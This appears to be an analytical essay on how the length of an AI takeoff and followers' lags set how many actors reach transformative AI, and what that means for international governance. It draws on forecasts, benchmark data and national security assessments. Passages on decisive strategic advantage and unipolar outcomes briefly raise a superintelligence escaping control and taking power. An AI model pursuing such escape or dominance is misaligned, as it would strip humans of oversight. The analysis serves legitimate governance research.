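# Slower AI Development, the Number of Actors That Reach Transformative AI, and the Case for International Governance

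## The question and the terms it needs

International AI governance means the treaties, shared standards and institutions through which states, and companies in different states, limit one another's development and use of artificial intelligence. People who study it disagree about how much the world needs it, partly because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. If one developer can go from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it in a few weeks, its rivals will hardly have time to react. If the same step takes several years, half a dozen companies and two or three governments may reach nearly the same level, each deciding alone how much risk to take. In that case, they seem to need agreements with one another.

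Written out, the thought is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Slower AI development lets more actors reach transformative AI before any of them pulls far ahead.
2. More actors at that point make a multipolar outcome likelier, one in which several of them keep real power.
3. Multipolar outcomes carry dangers that only joint rules can reduce.
4. So slower development strengthens the case for international governance.

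In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave two reasons to link slow development with many actors: developers would probably license out copies of a commercial system, and competitors would have time to catch up with alternatives of their own. They were unsure whether the result would be good. Addison's *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (2021) raises the worry behind premise 3, a race to the bottom in which each developer drops costly safety measures because the others do. In *The polarity problem*, however, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge multipolar outcomes safer for humanity than unipolar ones. That is compatible with premise 3 as stated, because a world with several powers could be safer than a world with one and still contain dangers that only joint rules can reduce.

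The conclusion can fail even if every premise is true, because "makes likelier" does not carry through a chain of premises the way "implies" does. Slower development might bring in more actors but also give one rich leader the years it needs to buy most of the world's chips, so its net effect on the final division of power could go either way. The conclusion also requires joint rules to matter more in a slow world than in a fast one, but premise 3 covers only the dangers of multipolar outcomes. A treaty meant to stop any one country or company from seizing control would matter most where a seizure is most likely, which is plausibly the fast world.

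### Definitions

*Transformative AI* is AI able to change the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, traces the idea to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Changes of that size show up late. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. Forecasters therefore want an earlier marker, and a convenient one is AI that can automate AI research. A company would reach that point when its systems could choose experiments, write code, run training and interpret results without its human researchers, even if nothing outside the company had changed yet.

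*Superhuman AI* surpasses the best human experts in every intellectual field. A system that was better at proofs than every mathematician but lost to good trial lawyers in court would not qualify. *Superintelligence* far surpasses the best human experts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests a gap like the one between people and "frogs or fieldmice".

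The *takeoff period* is the calendar time the leading actor takes to get from transformative to superhuman AI. For example, it is two years if the leading company automates its research in March 2029 and has superhuman AI in March 2031. Giving the length in months avoids most of the confusion caused by the words "slow" and "fast". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* starts from the observation that people who argue for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff turn out, when pressed, to mean quite different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, counted from human-level AI and called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call years slow and months fast, so an eight-month takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale and fast on theirs. The AI researcher Paul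 Christiano, as Sarma and colleagues explain, measured economic output instead, and called takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one.

An *actor* is a company, state or coalition that decides for itself how to develop and use its most capable AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are two actors. If the US government merged them into a national project, they would become one actor, and the number of actors would fall even though no company had fallen behind. *Lag* is the calendar time between the leader reaching a given level of capability and a follower reaching it. If the leader automates AI research in January and the follower does so in September, the lag is eight months. Lag has to refer to a particular level because a follower that is eight months behind at one level may be three or thirty months behind at the next.

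In a *unipolar outcome*, one actor ends up able to overrule all others. An example is a government whose AI could disable every foreign army, letting it get its way on any matter it cared about. In a *multipolar outcome*, two or more actors keep enough power that none can overrule the rest, as when the United States and China each retain AI and armed forces that the other cannot neutralize. Some writers use these terms differently. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, applies them to the takeoff itself, according to whether one system or organization gains a decisive lead in capability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count the superintelligent AI systems that end up shaping the future. The dominant actor could therefore be an AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive lead could turn the anarchy of international relations into a hierarchy, and that a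 superintelligence that escaped control might take the top place itself.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chooses to. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes it as a country's ability "to impose its will on everyone else". A country can have this advantage without using it. The United States may have had it after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, but it did not use them to dominate the world, which stayed multipolar. Readers of *Superintelligence 7* (2014), KatjaGrace's reading-group post on Bostrom's book, disagreed about whether the advantage was real. One held that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its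 territory and most of its manufacturing to the Germans, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

The size of the lead needed for a decisive advantage is also disputed. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals with today's systems but not against rivals only slightly behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the view that a leader could at some point make its advantage permanent.

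### Three meanings of "slower"

"Slower AI development" can mean that transformative AI arrives later, that the takeoff period is longer, or that actors deliberately hold back. The first two describe timing, and the third describes a choice that may affect either of them or neither.

A late arrival date, a slow takeoff and deliberate restraint do not always occur together. Suppose that chips stay scarce, a string of promising methods fails, and nobody automates AI research until 2050, even though no government has restricted anything and every company has gone as fast as it could. Then one company automates AI research in May, and its AI researchers improve their successors so quickly that it has superhuman AI three weeks later. Its closest rival was on course to automate research in September. In this case, transformative AI arrives late, but the takeoff is extremely fast and nobody has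 held back. Only one actor reaches transformative AI before the leader has superhuman AI, so a long wait does not guarantee that many actors will arrive together.

The opposite pairing, early arrival and a long takeoff, has more adherents. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk expect human-level AI very soon and a very slow transformation of the real world afterwards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once compared the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and picked "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" as the safest. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning, part of which is that a long delay lets unused computing power accumulate, which developers could later put into AI all at once. On that view, an earlier start makes takeoff slower. Cotra, by contrast, notes that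 someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect a later arrival. Both can be right, because if AI is hard to improve, arrival and takeoff will both take longer, but at any given level of difficulty, waiting may still make takeoff faster.

Premise 1 is most natural when "slower" refers to the takeoff period, because a longer takeoff directly gives followers more time to catch up before the leader's AI is superhuman. This is Bostrom's timing argument in brief. A later arrival of transformative AI could increase the number of actors only indirectly, for instance if knowledge spread or costs fell during the wait.

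Deliberate restraint can come from one actor alone or from a *common rule*, a limit that binds every actor at once. Two leading companies gave examples of these on November 30, 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The delay applied only to Anthropic, although Amodei also called for a general "speed limit". Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a common rule under which labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and would need safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than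 people AI can get*. A leader that stops alone lets its followers narrow the gap, whereas a common rule may preserve the actors' order or bring them close together at the limit, depending on its terms.

### Two counts of actors

The question "How many actors will there be?" can refer to either of two numbers. The arrival count is the number of actors that reach transformative AI before the leader has superhuman AI. The power count is the number that still hold real power afterwards. Premise 1 is about the arrival count, premise 3 is about the power count, and premise 2 has to connect the first to the second.

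The number of actors that reach transformative AI can be higher or lower than the number that hold power afterward. Five actors might arrive and only one remain, because the leader used a lead of a few months to gain control over the others or because the others merged with it. In the simplest model that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build, a second AI system can begin its takeoff at the same moment as the first and still lose, if attacks take less time to prepare than defenses. One actor might also arrive and several remain, because the leader shares its technology, declines to use its advantage, or is still deterred by its rivals' nuclear weapons. Evidence about today's close competition between companies therefore helps to estimate how many actors will arrive, but is much less useful for predicting who will hold power at the end.

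Agreement can lower the power count too, for example if six states with transformative AI form a world republic with inspectors and armed forces that no member could resist. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship both qualify. In Bostrom's account, a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does.

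The six-state republic is thus unipolar, because nobody can overrule it, and also the product of many actors, because six states made it and may still govern it by vote. Calling it only "unipolar" does not distinguish it from a conquest, while describing it only by its founders hides the danger, which Bostrom stresses, that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. Most proposals for AI treaties are far more modest. A limit on the size of training runs, with inspections, would leave each member its army and its ability to withdraw, so the world would stay multipolar. But governance strong enough to remove every danger that comes from having several powers would come close to making the world unipolar.

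### How much governance is needed, and how achievable it is

"Strengthens the case for international governance" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the *need* is greater, in that joint rules would improve outcomes by more. Or it may mean that governance is more worth pursuing, which depends on both the need and the *feasibility*, the chance that enough actors agree to the rules and follow them.

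*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing toward superintelligence. Under some conditions, both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears that it will pause while the other races on to a risky victory. The outcome then depends on trust and signals of intent. Under other conditions, the race is the only stable outcome, even if both states accept that it will probably end in ruin, because each fears the rival's first-mover advantage more than the catastrophe. The states then have a very strong need for a joint rule, but their own incentives rule it out. Among companies, the obstacles are partly practical. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will discover how difficult it is to pace the technology at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how.

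Extra actors may increase the need for international governance while making it less feasible. Suppose, for illustration, that with two actors, a joint rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and the actors have a 40% chance of agreeing on one. With six actors, the rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, but they have only a 10% chance of agreeing. The need, measured as the reduction in risk, triples from 5 percentage points to 15, but the expected benefit, which is the need multiplied by the chance of agreement, falls from 2 points to 1.5. A diplomat deciding where to spend the next five years would instead want to know how much that work would raise the 10% chance of agreement.

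## How the length of the takeoff period sets the number of actors

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the leading project's takeoff, from human-level AI to superintelligence, with how far behind the next project is. If the takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before any other project starts its own. If it lasts many years, several projects will probably be in takeoff at the same time, and none may ever get far ahead of the others. A takeoff of months or a few years could lead to either outcome, depending on how close the nearest rival is.

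Bostrom looked at past races, including those for nuclear weapons and spaceflight, to judge how close rivals usually are. According to KatjaGrace's summary of the chapter, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the United States. The United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. If AI lags fall in the same range, a three-week takeoff leaves every rival behind, and a ten-year takeoff gives at least the runner-up time to reach transformative AI too. For takeoffs lasting between about three months and four years, the historical range doesn't show whether a rival would get there in time.

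These examples are weak evidence about AI. Each was a race between two governments, so they show how far behind the runner-up was but nothing about a third or fourth competitor. The Soviet bomb project also had spies inside the Manhattan Project, so its 49-month lag partly reflects copying.

### Counting the actors

Bostrom makes the argument in words, but it is easy to put in symbols. Let *G* be the takeoff period in months, and measure each follower's lag at the transformative level. Then:

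*number of actors = 1 + number of followers whose lag is shorter than G*

Suppose that three followers reach transformative AI 4, 9 and 20 months after the leader. If the takeoff lasts 3 months, no follower reaches it before the takeoff ends, so the leader is the only actor. If the takeoff lasts 12 months, the followers at 4 and 9 months also reach it in that period, so there are three actors. If it lasts 30 months, all three followers do, so there are four.

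The number of actors rises in steps. Stretching the takeoff from 10 months to 19 adds no actors, but stretching it to 21 adds one. Beyond 20 months, extra time makes no difference unless somebody new enters the race. So even if the lags never change, slower development means more actors only when the slowdown is long enough to let in another follower.

Nobody knows the lags in advance, so a simple approach is to assume that followers arrive at random and independently, at an average rate of *r* a month. A takeoff of *G* months then has an expected *rG* followers, or 1 + *rG* actors including the leader. If a follower arrives every six months on average, *r* is 1/6, and the expected number of actors is 1.5 for a 3-month takeoff, 3 for a 12-month takeoff and 6 for a 30-month takeoff. The chance that no follower arrives in time is *e* to the power −*rG*, which is 61%, 14% and less than 1% for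 those three takeoffs.

This version assumes an unlimited number of followers, so it overstates the count for long takeoffs. A count of six actors after 30 months requires six organizations with enough money, chips and skilled people to reach transformative AI.

It also shows why an average takeoff length can mislead. Suppose the takeoff is equally likely to last 3 months or 33. The average is 18 months, and the expected number of actors is 4, the same as if the takeoff were certain to last 18 months. But the chance that the leader is alone is about 31%, compared with 5% for a certain 18 months, because there is a 50% chance of a takeoff so short that hardly anyone could match the leader. A government worried about a single dominant actor therefore needs to know the odds of a very short takeoff as well as the average length.

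### When everyone slows down together

In these examples, a longer takeoff adds actors because the lags stay the same. If whatever slows the leader also slows the followers, the number of actors may not increase.

If every figure in the 12-month case doubles, the takeoff lasts 24 months and the followers arrive after 8, 18 and 40 months. The first two still arrive before the takeoff ends and the third does not, so there are still three actors. The random version gives the same result, because *rG* does not change if *G* doubles and followers arrive half as often. The number of actors depends only on the ratio of each lag to the takeoff period, which stays the same when a slowdown multiplies both by the same number.

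A slowdown need not lengthen the takeoff and the lags in the same proportion. If the leader's takeoff doubles to 24 months but the lags grow by only a tenth, to 4.4, 9.9 and 22 months, there are four actors. If the takeoff instead grows by a third, to 16 months, while the lags double to 8, 18 and 40, there are only two actors, one fewer than without the slowdown. Export controls on chips might have this effect if they delayed foreign followers much more than the leader. In general, if the takeoff grows by a factor *a* and the lags by a factor *b*, slower development can add actors only when *a* is larger than *b*.

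Which factor is larger depends on why development is slow. If AI research becomes much harder just past the transformative level, the leader slows down, but its followers are still working on problems it has already solved. *G* grows and the lags do not, which is the best case for premise 1. An electricity shortage that halved every company's research speed from today onward would be much closer to the proportional case. KatjaGrace observes that early in a takeoff, before an AI project produces most of its own improvements, most of them come from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast.

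When companies copy the leader, their lag does not grow in proportion to the length of the takeoff. Suppose that a Chinese company needs nine months to reproduce a method after an American company has shown that it works. If the American company's takeoff lasts twice as long, the copying still takes nine months. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. Unlike in the proportional objection, however, a company that only copies stays the same number of months behind when the leader slows, so a longer takeoff gives more copiers time to enter.

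Leaks could shorten the copying time without removing it. Bostrom thought that even a rival that watched the leader closely might need months to change its approach. When KatjaGrace hosted a discussion of his chapter, a reader called Larks asked why a rival with the leader's code could not run it as soon as the leader did. Another reader, DanielFilan, suggested two possible reasons: the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology would not win, and the leader's code might suit different computing resources from the rival's. Slower research by the leader would not necessarily lengthen either delay.

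The time needed to buy chips also depends only partly on the speed of research. Suppose the follower 20 months behind needs 18 of those months to get chips and build a data centre, and two for research. If research becomes half as fast everywhere, the follower's lag grows to 22 months, while the leader's takeoff grows from 12 months to 24. The follower now arrives before the leader's takeoff ends, so there are four actors instead of three.

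The leader can lengthen its takeoff only so much by doing less research, because its own supply of chips also keeps growing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company whose computing power doubles every six months whatever it decides. The company's takeoff lasts 18 months if it uses half of its compute to make its models more capable. Cutting that share to a quarter lengthens the takeoff to only 22.1 months, because the company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. In the example with lags of 4, 9 and 20 months, those four extra months are still enough to let in the last follower, provided that the followers do not cut their own research.

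### What determines the length

Premise 1 therefore holds only if takeoff is long for reasons that slow the followers less than the leader. Most accounts of takeoff length start from a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more.

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2014 essay on slow development and many actors, works out the mathematics of this loop in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Economists often write the rate at which capability *A* improves as *kAʳ*, where *r* measures returns rather than the arrival rate above. If *r* is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity at a definite date. Nobody takes the infinity literally, but such equations suggest that the last stretch of a takeoff could be over almost at once. Ord objects that they treat the loop as continuous, when real improvements come in rounds. A company has to design, train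 and deploy a new model before that model can help with the next one.

Ord calls the duration of one round the *generation time*. The takeoff period is the sum of the generation times between transformative and superhuman AI, so it is short if a few rounds are enough or if each round is quick.

A toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 shows how much depends on how quickly each round of improvement can be completed. Suppose that AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. Each time they double computing speed, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the following ones take one year, six months, three months and so on, and the whole infinite series takes four years. This works only if the time per doubling can keep shrinking toward zero. If no doubling can take less than three months,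 ten doublings take 63 months instead of just under 48, and every further doubling adds another three.

Ord proves that in a model with separate rounds, capability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the generation times (how long each round takes) add up to a finite total. Generation times can keep shrinking and still add up to an infinite total, as they do if the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get close to zero, and a minimum generation time would put a lower bound on the takeoff period. If superhuman AI were six rounds away and each round took at least two months, the takeoff would last at least a year, which is enough time for the followers that are 4 and 9 months behind.

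The floor depends on which part of AI development is being improved. Ord's examples of improvement loops range from seconds, for the software that directs a model's work, through months, for large training runs, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. The loops that take seconds probably do not lead far on their own, since rewriting the surrounding software soon stops helping if the model stays the same. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* similarly ranks software improvement as the fastest loop and chip production as the slowest, because chip production requires new factories. If software improvements alone can take AI from transformative to superhuman, takeoff could last months. If progress has to wait for new factories, takeoff will probably last years, and followers may be able to buy some of the chips.

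Ord considers it especially plausible that growth speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, then settles at a fast but steady percentage rate when the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally levels off. Even on this path, if AI made research ten times faster throughout, steps that would have taken human researchers 15 years would take 18 months.

Ord also told Wiblin (2026) that AI improving itself probably will not cause an intelligence explosion, although he does not rule one out. The economist Robin Hanson gave an earlier reason for doubt, which KatjaGrace quotes. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices, and he found that most progress in big systems came from getting many details right. If superhuman AI requires thousands of small improvements, takeoff could last many years,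 and a lag of two or three years would no longer stop a follower from reaching it too.

An accelerating takeoff also makes a given lag a bigger disadvantage. In Gan's model, capability runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and the leader needs about 15 of its 18 months to reach 0.5. A follower that retraced the same path three months later would be at only 0.5 when the leader finished, and one nine months behind would be at about 0.18. The formula counts both as actors because both have reached transformative AI, but their AI would be much weaker than the leader's at that point. Bostrom made the same point about a project that starts its takeoff just behind the leader. The arrival count can therefore be high even while the leader's advantage is growing quickly.

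### Forecasts of the takeoff period

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. Their starting point is the *Automated Coder*, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines as the level at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is close to superhuman AI.

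The Automated Coder comes somewhat before AI that can automate AI research as a whole. Automating research also requires what forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from the results. Forecasts that start from the Automated Coder therefore cover a bit more than the takeoff period.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the speed of takeoff depends on how much automated coding helps before research runs short of computing power for experiments, how good the AI's research taste is at that point, and whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. To isolate the last factor, the forecasters considered a case where only taste improves after AI research is fully automated. With median settings, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the simulations,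 each doubling is shorter than the one before, and in 17% it takes less than 0.7 times as long.

Small differences in that ratio have a large effect on the number of actors. Suppose superhuman AI is five doublings away and the first takes four months. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, the takeoff lasts about 11 months, and the followers at 4 and 9 months arrive in time. If each takes 1.2 times as long, the takeoff lasts about 30 months, and the follower at 20 months also arrives in time. Takeoffs in the model are faster than this calculation suggests, because computing power and coding also keep improving.

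With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance that the whole span from the Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than one year, and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. Lifland's own forecast was faster, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the chance that AI might also automate chip design, chip production and much of the wider economy, and because companies with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs less computing power. In an older forecast, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the researcher Tom Davidson guessed that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless people chose to go slower. Gan's figure of 18 months from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and illustrates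 one scenario.

A 2026 update from the AI Futures Project made the model's takeoffs somewhat slower. The forecasters now simulate the leading company's training runs, because many software improvements help only after the company has trained a new model with them. The need to train a new model sets the kind of minimum generation time that Ord describes. The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland again sped up the takeoff to allow for automation of hardware and the economy. Brendan Halstead gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of a six-month minimum length, to allow for bottlenecks that the model might miss. He also gave each one a maximum of two, five or ten years, or none, with equal probability, because AI-driven hardware research would make takeoffs longer than five years quite unlikely.

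All the forecasts in the update assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government limits or voluntary pauses. They therefore estimate how much time followers would have if nobody deliberately slowed development.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from the AI evaluation organization METR, points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and that changing one of them can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That criticism concerns arrival dates, but the takeoff forecasts come from the same model, and Kokotajlo has written that he trusts it less on takeoff than on timelines. Sarma and colleagues want independent experts to challenge the assumptions behind takeoff analyses as rigorously as experts do in climate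 modelling. Even observing the start of a takeoff may not settle the question, because Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how growth will continue.

Still, the formula can show how much the disagreement about takeoff length matters. The table uses the lags from the earlier example. For the random version, it assumes an average of one new follower every six months.

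| Takeoff period | Actors, with lags of 4, 9 and 20 months | Expected actors, with random arrivals | Chance that the leader is alone, with random arrivals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 1 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 37% |
| 12 months | 3 | 3 | 14% |
| 18 months | 3 | 4 | 5% |
| 36 months | 4 | 7 | 0.2% |

Lifland's odds imply a 70% chance that the span from the Automated Coder to superintelligence lasts at least a year, and a 40% chance that it lasts at least three. If followers lag the leader by 4, 9 and 20 months, there is at least a 70% chance of three or more actors and at least a 40% chance of four. Using the model's odds before Lifland's adjustment raises these figures to 74% and 57%. The leader would be alone only if the span were four months or less, and the chance of that is only part of the 30% that Lifland gives to spans under a year. These odds somewhat overstate followers'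 chances, because superintelligence comes later than superhuman AI and so gives them longer to arrive.

The same odds imply that the number of actors depends heavily on how far each company trails the leader. The AI Futures Project's 2026 update cites a gap of about seven months between the best American and Chinese models. If the gap were still that size when the leader reached the Automated Coder, a Chinese company would have at least a 70% chance of reaching it before the leader had superintelligence. For a company two years behind, the chance would be between 40% and 70%, and Lifland's figures don't allow a more precise estimate.

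## How far followers are behind the leader, and why

Evaluators estimate a lag in months by converting test scores into time, and the conversion can mislead even when the scores are right. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Epoch AI's newsletter noted two days later. According to Epoch AI, the top score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 5 points take about 4.3 months, so OpenAI seemed to be four months behind. But eight days after Fable's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes the two models as topping the index.

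Training a large model takes months, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have been nearly ready when Fable 5.2 came out eight days before it. The 4.3-month gap was between Anthropic's new model and OpenAI's old one. OpenAI's actual lag in reaching a score of about 174 was roughly a week.

The same gap in points also amounts to fewer months when the frontier moves faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. A rise from there to 174 in November works out at about 27 points a year, and at that rate a 5-point gap equals a little over two months. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in early November, so the two scores may not be fully comparable.

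### The latest measurements

The same data can be used to measure lags between the top American companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2 in December 2025. Anthropic passed that score eight weeks later with Claude Opus 4.6, Google ten weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Meta almost four months later with Muse Spark. The uncertainty ranges of all four models overlap, so even their order is uncertain. It is also unclear which company led, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out 23 days before the standard version of GPT-5.2 and scored almost the same.

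Chinese models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are further behind. The figures in the table come partly from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute.

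| Follower and leader | What the tests covered | When | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Chinese and US models | General capability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Cyber, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight and closed models | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
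| Open-weight and closed models | Cyber | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Open-weight and closed models | Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these rows partly describe the same companies. More recently, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months.

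CAISI reached its eight-month estimate by comparing the capabilities of the best Chinese and American models over time. To measure capability, it treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model with capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)), and finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On the resulting scale, a model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

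The choice of tests changed the estimated lag by half a year. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI's suite, which it fixed in advance, included tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro and the American models were almost equal on competition mathematics, but on a non-public test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. I expect such tuning to inflate followers' scores more than leaders'.

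The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Requiring the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher raised the average to six months.

Percentage gaps in performance are an even poorer measure of how far behind a follower is in time. Caixin Global (2026) cited Stanford's AI Index for a 2.7% performance gap between the top American and Chinese models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3% the lowest on record. On the Epoch index, a model 2.7% below a score of 160 would be 4.3 points behind, or nearly four months if scores rise by 14 points a year. But that index's zero point is arbitrary, so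 adding 100 to every score would shrink the percentage gap without changing any model.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking gaps. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. If a follower is 8 points behind, the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 10, the backward-looking gap is about 7 months and the forward-looking gap is 9.6 months. Most published lags are backward-looking, but the number of actors in a takeoff depends on when followers will arrive.

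### What the scores leave out

All these lags compare models that evaluators could test. If the leader finishes its best model four months before releasing it and the follower finishes its own one month before, the true lag is three months longer than the gap between the release dates. Epoch AI warns that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

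An average can also hide a weakness in one field. scaling01 thought Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 made the American lead look less clear when it came out in July 2026. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. The lag that matters for reaching transformative AI is the lag in automating AI research, which a general index measures only indirectly.

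Companies with equal scores can also differ in research capacity. If a follower matches the leader's model but has a tenth of the leader's chips, both would count as actors, but the follower could run only about a tenth as many copies of its model to do AI research.

### What lets followers catch up

The time it takes to copy a rival's methods is the clearest example of a delay that is fixed in calendar time, and so does not get longer when takeoff is slower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

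Followers spend much of the copying time working out which reported ideas matter and then training a new model. Training alone might take three months. Faster AI could shorten the work of identifying which ideas matter, once a follower's own AI can do the engineering, so copying may be less tied to calendar time in future than it has been so far.

SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company makes an advance, then others reverse-engineer it and close the gap until the next advance. If advances come every 12 months and copying takes seven, followers are level with the leader for five months in each cycle. If advances come every six months, followers are still copying one when the next arrives.

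Methods also spread when researchers change employers, and how fast this happens depends more on hiring and contracts than on AI progress. But researchers move in both directions. Epoch AI gives the examples of moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, which has less compute, and from universities to industry, which has more. It also estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, which helps the leaders keep their staff.

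Open-weight releases remove most of a follower's delay. A company that downloads a model needs chips to run it but does not have to train it, so it can reach that model's level within days. How often this happens depends on developers, whose policies on releasing weights have shifted. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek's success with open ones, while Alibaba and Meta showed signs of moving toward closed models. A slower takeoff gives developers more time to publish weights but does not make them more willing to do so.

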